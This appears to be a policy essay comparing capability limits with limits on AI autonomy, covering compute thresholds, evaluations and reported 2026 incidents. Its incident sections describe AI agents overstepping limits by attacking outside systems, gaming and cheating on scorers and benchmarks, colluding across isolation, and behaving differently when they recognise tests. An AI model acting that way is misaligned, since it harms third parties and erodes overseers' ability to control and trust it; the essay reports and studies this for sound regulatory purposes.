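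A model is planning when it uses written reasoning to search over possible outcomes. Some written reasoning involves no planning. For example, multiplying two long numbers takes many steps but involves no choice between outcomes. A regulator who classified every reasoning model as a planner would therefore include some uses that are closer to arithmetic.

In Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, o1 had a much higher capability score despite an almost identical pretraining loss. If written search caused most of that gain, planning adds a great deal to language models' general ability. But OpenAI also trained o1 with additional reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't separate what the model learned in training from what it gained by reasoning for longer.

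Researchers could test how much o1 depends on reasoning before it answers by training a second model to give o1's final answers without the reasoning, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. If the second model did nearly as well on new problems, the reasoning would matter mainly as a source of training data. The chess results suggest that some of the ability would transfer and some would be lost.

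Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training AI for difficult tasks produces goal-seeking systems. In support, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, mentions that o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and that another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out computer programs).

Both incidents are evidence that capable models can find unexpected ways to complete a task, but weaker evidence that capability inevitably brings this behaviour, because AI companies are also trying to build agents. The same page acknowledges that they do this for business reasons. When a company trains for capability and agency together, the finished model can't show whether one would have appeared without the other.

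### Gwern's case for agents

Developers might build agents even if they could get impressive results without them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform *tools*, meaning systems that only provide information for people to act on. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. It searches over outcomes, so a tool can also be a planner.

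Relying on a person to help make decisions can limit a system's speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, making the software infinitely fast would only double the system's speed. The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the human player at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

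Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose their own data, computations and actions. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a material cracks. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly 100 measurements to find that point to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only seven. To find the point to within a tenth of a degree, it needs roughly 1,000 random measurements or ten chosen ones.

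A system that decides how long to work on each part of a problem can save its effort for the difficult parts. A system that acts can also gain experience that no existing dataset contains. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then played against itself, where it reached positions and tried tactics that the human games didn't include. According to Gwern, this raised it from professional to superhuman level.

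Another, more formal argument is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data and a long enough horizon it should do at least as well as any tool. It could do better whenever an action helps.

These arguments use a very broad idea of action. Gwern sees a kind of agency in a network giving more weight to one part of a sentence than another, and in a separate program adjusting a network's design. Neither requires a long-term goal. The system testing the material only has to identify the single most informative measurement, as Scientist AI would when it proposes experiments. A ban on long-term planners could leave most of these advantages intact.

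Pretraining also poses a difficulty for the argument, because language models acquire much of their ability by predicting text that somebody else chose. Pachocki thinks later training mostly draws this ability out. Gwern partly allows for this, describing reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. On that view, a model might learn most of what it knows from prediction but still need to become an agent to make full use of it.

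### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thinks the practical reasons for building a general agent are surprisingly weak. He argues that people want AI to provide services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these requires every ability at once. A general agent's apparent advantage is that it can take on new tasks, but a collection of AI systems that can develop new services could do this too.

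Suppose a laboratory wants a new antibiotic. One service could suggest molecules, another could predict which are toxic, and a third could work out how to make them, while independent services checked for mistakes. Each would stop once it finished its own task. Drexler thinks this arrangement is easier to test than a single agent, because developers can check each component separately and compare competing ones.

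Drexler also disputes that stronger optimization produces broader goals. If a developer optimizes a system hard for a bounded task, computing time used for anything else is wasted, so further optimization should make the system more focused on the task. This argument applies only to bounded tasks. Drexler recognizes that people may build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and considers these a particularly difficult problem.

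He also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He says advanced services would make a general agent easier to build, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it.

Large language models have weakened part of his argument. He thought building one agent with general abilities would be more complicated than combining specialized components, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Companies also sell agents built on these models, so Gwern was probably more accurate about what customers would want. But this doesn't show that the same services need agents, and developers still adapt general models to particular jobs.

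Drexler's proposal also includes planning. He expects a self-driving car to have a planning component, and some of the AI services he proposes would design complex engineering projects. He and Gwern disagree mainly about whether planning has to belong to one system with broad goals and the freedom to act on them. If Drexler is right, a ban like Cohen's would limit capability much less than a ban on all search.

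### From games to open-ended research

The chess and Sokoban experiments are very different from a two-year research project. Both games have fixed rules and a clear test for winning. Ruoss's network played well from positions it had never seen, but those positions followed the same rules as its training data. Gillen and Barnett's argument that hard science requires consequentialist systems is about obstacles nobody has anticipated, and a new chess position doesn't really test how a system handles those.

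Training would also be much harder without an equivalent of Stockfish to evaluate scientific decisions. A database of 100,000 finished research projects, each with a record of 50 decisions, would provide 5 million examples, about one for every 3,000 that Ruoss and colleagues used. Each example would show only what happened after the choice the researchers made, whereas Stockfish estimated the value of every legal move. A network trained on so little information might have to plan, by working out the consequences of its options when it runs.

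An AI system might not have to look very far ahead to do difficult research. It could recommend one experiment, wait for the result and recommend another, relying on trained judgment about which experiments tend to be useful. People could carry out the experiments and stop the project at any point. How much difficult research such a system could do matters for regulation, but we can't learn this from experiments on games and rhymes.

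A more direct test would give two copies of the same model unsolved research problems of different lengths. Developers would let one copy reason about long sequences of experiments and train the other to name only the next experiment, without written reasoning. If the second copy fell further behind as projects became longer, this would support Gillen and Barnett. A small, steady gap would suggest that regulators could restrict long-term planning without giving up most of what AI could contribute to science, although researchers would still have to check whether the second copy had learned to plan internally.

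## How much catastrophic risk remains without autonomous planning?

Suppose regulators could stop AI systems from planning and acting without supervision, but left their capability unchanged. This would remove some catastrophic risks, but not those where people do the planning themselves or where the harm doesn't depend on anyone's plan.

| Route | Who sets the aim | Does an AI system have to plan and act by itself? |
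|---|---|---|
| Misuse of answers | A person | No, the person does both |
| Mass persuasion | Usually a person or company | It has to send messages that nobody approves, but needs no long-term plan |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Nobody in particular | It has to do people's jobs with little supervision, but needs no long-term plan |
| Loss of control to a planner | The system itself, or a person whose instructions it exceeds | Yes |

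If the same model would have caused a harm without tools, a limit on autonomy could not have prevented it. If a weaker model with the same freedom would have caused the harm, a limit on capability could not have prevented it. If the harm would not have happened in either case, it required both capability and freedom, and limiting either one might have been enough to prevent it.

### A laboratory trial of AI advice

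A terrorist who wanted a biological weapon could use AI purely as an adviser. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such advice helps beginners in a real laboratory.

In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks model how someone would make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI models. That half had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

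Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because these numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

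AI looks somewhat more useful in the smaller steps. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Wrong answers were part of the problem, and for one task the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

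Anthropic found that people wrote better plans with Claude Opus 4, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of this improvement could disappear when people have to do the physical work. However, the two studies used different tasks and participants.

People carried out every physical step in the trial, so any harm from this kind of advice would not require an autonomous AI. A weaker model would presumably give worse advice, which supports the case for regulating capability. But the trial gives little evidence that the danger was already large in mid-2025. It also doesn't establish how useful the much stronger models of late 2026 would be, or how much AI helps trained biologists, who already know the basic techniques.

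### Persuasion by conversation

AI systems can also persuade people through answers alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

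The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points further, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further, even with cash prizes and about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

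The AI's advantage over experts seems to come mostly from the speed and length of its replies, which averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, and limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. The difference fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

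The AI persuaders didn't need a long-term plan or a goal of their own, because the researchers gave them a position and told them to argue for it with information. Earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, so a weak enough model would not have had this advantage. But the study's AI systems included GPT-4o, from 2024, so a cap on the capability of future models may do little to limit AI persuasion.

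AI's other advantage is that it can hold thousands of conversations at once. At 14 minutes each, a canvasser could have about 34 conversations in an eight-hour day, so reaching a million voters would take about 29,000 working days. The AI needs autonomy only in the weak sense that nobody approves each message, which is already true of chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company or government that controlled a popular one could slant its answers without building an agent.

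It is much less clear that persuasion on this scale would lead to catastrophe. The participants had agreed to have these conversations, and in a real campaign the other side could use AI too. Persuasion may be more dangerous when it supports another route to catastrophe. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on its auditors, which would weaken any rule that relies on human approval.

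### Losing influence without a rogue system

People could also gradually lose control of their future without an attacker, a disobedient AI system or any single dramatic advance in capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

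Suppose an insurance company replaces 400 claims assessors with an AI service. The service reads one claim, decides whether to pay it, and stops. It makes no long-term plans, and each claim takes far fewer steps than a limit like Osogami's would probably allow. But if most employers make similar choices, a large part of the population could lose its income and bargaining power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by their causes. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and doesn't attribute it to any single agent or event. In its model, better AI leads to wider use, which displaces workers until some can't afford basic needs. Reducing this risk would then depend largely on policies for how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

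Without tools, the same models could still advise managers and ministers, but AI usually has to be able to do workers' jobs to replace them. A much weaker model would do those jobs too badly for employers to rely on. This route needs capability and some autonomy, but not long-term planning, so Cohen's ban would leave most of it open. A limit on capability would close off more of it by restricting which jobs AI could take over. But any rule that judges one system at a time will miss part of the problem, because harm can occur without any single system doing anything unacceptable.

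The scenario is also speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts like this one, notes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. There is reason to doubt this, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote, strike and refuse to buy, and they might slow the adoption of AI long before they lose the power to do so.

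### Spies who delegated the work

Hackers have already used AI agents in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. These figures come from the company's own investigation, so outsiders can't easily check them.

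Without tools, Claude could still have explained techniques and written plans for the hackers to follow. But if people did only 10–20% of the work, doing all of it would have taken them five to ten times the effort. The tools probably affected the campaign's scale more than whether it was possible.

At that scale, the campaign needed a model that was both capable and free to use tools. Anthropic said the attack relied on abilities that had barely existed a year earlier, and even so the agent sometimes claimed to have found information it hadn't.

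It gives little support to rules that depend on human approval, however, because the people supervising the agent were the attackers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

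OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, with the filters that block hacking switched off. Each task told an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. By mistake, an estimated 30–40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

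This resembles the tampering with rewards that Cohen predicts. But these agents ran for days, not years, so a law restricted to very long horizons might not have covered them. In a post from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on the post suggests that lasting goals may not be necessary either. A system that tries very hard to finish a task may find that hiding information or influencing its evaluator helps.

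Seeking a high score doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Other agents recruited them, partly by arguing that the recruits had nothing left to lose. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of this behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no cases of Sol lying to them but couldn't rule it out.

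The same models without tools could not have attacked anyone. It is harder to tell whether a weaker model would have. About 95% of the attacking agents used an unreleased research model and about 5% used Sol, but these shares depend partly on how many copies of each model OpenAI ran. Many of the agents also joined an operation that others had already organised. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a long time.

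The incident is the best real example for people who want to limit autonomy and access. A reliable barrier between the agents and the internet would have prevented it, however capable the agents were. OpenAI has since stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training.

### Different models with the same freedom

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 112 runs involved the same task but no such action, so freedom to act wasn't enough by itself to cause one.

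AISI then built a safe simulation to study this behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on. They measured how often a model tried a *supply-chain attack*, which means hiding harmful code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the software's developers had nothing to do with the challenge. The researchers switched off the safeguards OpenAI normally uses to block hacking.

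Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went as far as delivering the harmful code in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios.

These figures reflect both willingness to misbehave and ability to do so, so the higher rates among more capable models may not mean that those models are more willing. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step, such as creating a false identity. A weaker model might score low because it ran out of time, and Souly and colleagues treat all the rates as lower limits. Astra may also have acted more freely because it recognized that it was in a simulation.

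The researchers clarified the instructions in the ten scenarios that had produced the most trouble by adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as permitted was forbidden. Astra then took unsanctioned action in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. The same automatic reply always told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

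### Willingness and ability

Other evidence doesn't show misbehaviour rising steadily with capability. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed AISI's July incident in simulation and tested several models in it. GPT-5.5 frequently attacked, although it had never completed an attack in the other simulation. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 frequently attacked too, but the newer Opus 5.5 did not. The researchers think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

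AISI has also tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and every model attempted it. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the older of the two OpenAI models cheated more. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. This appears to conflict with AISI's simulation, but OpenAI's finding covers a broad set of tests, while AISI's simulation was a narrow test designed to provoke a particular kind of attack.

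Results track ability much more clearly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the target systems in every run they completed. Sol had the same goal and starting point but failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

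The job was easier in the test than it would be at many real companies, because no human defenders were watching and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the test is good evidence that a weaker model with the same freedom can be much less dangerous.

It helps to separate three factors:

P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

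A newer model can break its rules less often than an older one and still cause more harm if more of its attempts succeed. For example, if the older model breaks its rules in 14% of runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, it causes harm in 0.14% of runs. With the same opportunities, a newer model that breaks its rules in 8% of runs and succeeds in half of those attempts would cause harm in 4% of runs, almost 30 times as often.

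Limiting autonomy or access mainly reduces the first factor, and limiting capability mainly reduces the third. The factors aren't fully independent, because a very capable agent can create its own opportunities by escaping the environment its developer put it in.

### Good answers and bad actions

Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what a model does with what it says when questioned. They stopped Mythos 5 shortly before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that it relies on during long tasks, adding evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in simulation or asked it about its situation.

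It took four edits on average before Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

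A regulator who tested these models only by asking questions would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about how they behave as agents. This supports testing autonomous behaviour directly, even under a law triggered mainly by capability. It also suggests that a model that can identify harmful actions when asked may still take them during a long task.

In many of the runs, the models justified the attack by claiming that the target was part of a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave plainly invalid reasons. For example, it inferred that a developer was an AI system because the developer's project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. In these runs, the attack didn't seem to serve a secret long-term aim. The model was trying to solve its task and reasoned badly about who would get hurt.

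### From incidents to loss of control

None of these incidents came close to a lasting loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after most of the agents' runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. The agents were mainly trying to pass a test, whereas the theory of loss of control concerns systems that seek power to secure a goal over a long period.

The incidents show that developers can lose control of agents for several days without noticing, even when the agents have no unusual goals. A similar failure would be far more serious if the agents had access to weapons, power grids or the training of their successors, and could hide their activity for months. Such agents would need both the capability to defeat human defenders and enough freedom to try.

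Limiting either capability or autonomy could prevent harm by this route, so a regulator could reasonably choose whichever limit is easier to enforce. Harmful advice requires neither tools nor planning by the AI system, so only a limit on capability could prevent it. Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking systems, so even someone who accepts it needs a separate estimate for misuse to judge how much of the total risk a limit on autonomy would remove.

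## Which can regulators measure and enforce?

A regulator can enforce a limit on capability or autonomy only if it can measure the target before anyone gets hurt and outsiders can check the result. Evasion should also be hard. No available target does well on all three criteria, and training compute, the easiest to measure early, is a fairly weak guide to danger.

### Counting training compute

A developer can work out training compute before training starts. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's science service, covers two ways to estimate it. One is the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Osogami applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

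6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one H100 chip would need about 25 million hours to do the same job. An inspector could therefore check a developer's declared figure against its chip use. If a developer declared a tenth of this compute but its cloud bills showed 25 million chip-hours, it would have to explain how it used the remaining hours.

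*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules it surveyed rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A developer could therefore understate the size of a training run, leave it out or split it across reporting boundaries. Very large runs are still fairly hard to hide because they need so many chips.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

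Better methods and data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took C FLOP will take C / g^t after t years. After two years, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 if g is 3, or about 2.8 × 10^23 if g is 6. The new model would be far below the EU's threshold, though it could do the same things as an older model above it.

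Policy papers often use the threefold rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. It also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching the same capability to about one-fifteenth in two years.

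The threefold rate seems to come from a single 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months converts to yearly factors of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, 2 to 6, and also cites a 2024 study, so the two sources may rely on the same estimate and not be independent evidence.

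Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold by a different method. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale, then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k was 0.168, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

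The weak point is k, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family at a time gives annual factors of about 4, 5 or 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. Anson Ho, the lead author, later made a rough guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He has little confidence in any precise figure and says most published estimates barely include improvements in reasoning training.

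MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these central estimates. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each capability level. This is probably the most relevant quantity for a threshold, because a developer trying to stay below the threshold would copy the known method that uses the least compute. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

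| Annual improvement | Source of the estimate | Compute after two years for what took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | 2024 study, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Rounded figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10× | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^23 |
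| 60× | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^21 |

These rates may not apply to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms might have made training only 20 times more efficient over ten years, less than the improvement in hardware. If so, someone with a small hidden cluster benefits much less than a company training just below 10^25 FLOP. However, the paper extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of recent models.

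A regulator updating the threshold also has to decide whether to raise or lower it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years to stay at the same distance from the largest models. It would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering the same capability, if the compute needed for that capability drops threefold a year. Someone worried about help with known weapons should want the threshold to fall, since that help doesn't become safer when better models appear. But a lower threshold would cover many more developers each year.

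The EU has done neither. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. A limit on perplexity would partly avoid this problem.

### Computation while a model runs

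A company can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use tools. None of the thresholds that Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed in the EU, the US and the UK attaches any duty to this inference compute. (The American one was in an executive order that the government has since revoked.)

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. For early reasoning models in general, the central estimate is about tenfold, though the additional reasoning training probably increased compute by less than 20%.

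Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 20% for reasoning training, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. On some science and mathematics tests, the model might still do as well as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Reasoning also helps much less with some tasks, such as writing fiction.

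Epoch AI attributes about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning at run time. California's law counts reinforcement learning, so a developer's total would include the training but not the longer reasoning.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second threshold as a possible repair. The rules would apply to any model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also to models above perhaps 10^24 if their later training lets them make good use of inference compute. This would cover the model in the example, but it would also cover many weaker ones, and regulators would have to define "good use". The essay also notes that many current techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help, so a small model can't always make up for a lack of training.

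A limit on inference compute itself looks like the obvious alternative. Osogami gives four reasons why it would fail:

- Researchers know much less about how inference compute affects ability than they do about training compute. The effect varies with the task, the model and the method of search.
- Many people can run the same agent in parallel, without knowing about each other. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a dangerous loophole, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, even if every run stays within the limit.
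- It is unclear where one run ends. An agent can store its results for another agent to use, so a cheap run may depend on an expensive earlier one.
- An agent that keeps learning can turn inference into training. It might search at length for a good sequence of steps, then train its language model to produce the sequence immediately.

The fourth reason is probably the hardest to address, because the search may be over before anyone uses the resulting system. For example, most of the computation behind the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations took place before the network played a move. Cloud companies could help address the second reason by adding up each customer's use. But customers can open several accounts, and closely monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

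### Tests that miss abilities

Capability evaluations measure more directly what matters, which is what a finished model can do. But a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the best way to use the model, a problem called *under-elicitation*. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt, testers who allow five attempts will see a success about 10% of the time. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success.

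The amount of reasoning that testers allow can make a similar difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning on, and in Epoch AI's comparison, more reasoning tended to bring larger gains. A regulator would therefore need to specify the tools, time and number of attempts in a test. Even then, someone may invent a better method after the model is on sale, so a result can go out of date without any change to the model.

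### Models that recognize tests

In arguing against relying on tests, Cohen assumed that future agents would learn to recognize them. Current models already can, though not perfectly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

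Those rates cover only cases where a model mentions the test, and it may notice without saying so. Li and colleagues therefore asked each of 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

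This is a better measure of whether a model can recognize a test than of whether it will do so unprompted, because asking the question draws attention to the possibility. A model could also answer dishonestly. The records of real use came from public sources that may not resemble a company's traffic. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the most capable, so the figures may be too low for the latest ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the problem in open models too, after experiments on 37 of them.

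Recognising a test affects how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation. The model then behaved covertly more often, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Ordinary tests may therefore make such a model look safer than it is. They can also make a model look less safe than it is, since it may attack a target because it thinks the target is simulated.

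Models' ability to recognize tests mainly undermines tests of whether they would deceive people or escape control. Tests for misuse are less affected, since a model without hidden goals has no obvious reason to do badly on them. Li and colleagues want testers to publish how easily models can recognize each test alongside its results. A regulator could require this fairly cheaply, and could give less weight to good behaviour in tests that models easily recognize.

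### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much a model can do alone is METR's *time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or might fail it.

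The time horizon therefore measures capability on long software tasks and doesn't depend on how much freedom anyone gives the model. It used to be precise enough for a rough threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

The June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to interpret, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. The estimate depends on how the scorer treats these attempts:

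| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the second and third estimates. If a law set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would be below it under the usual method and above it under the other two.

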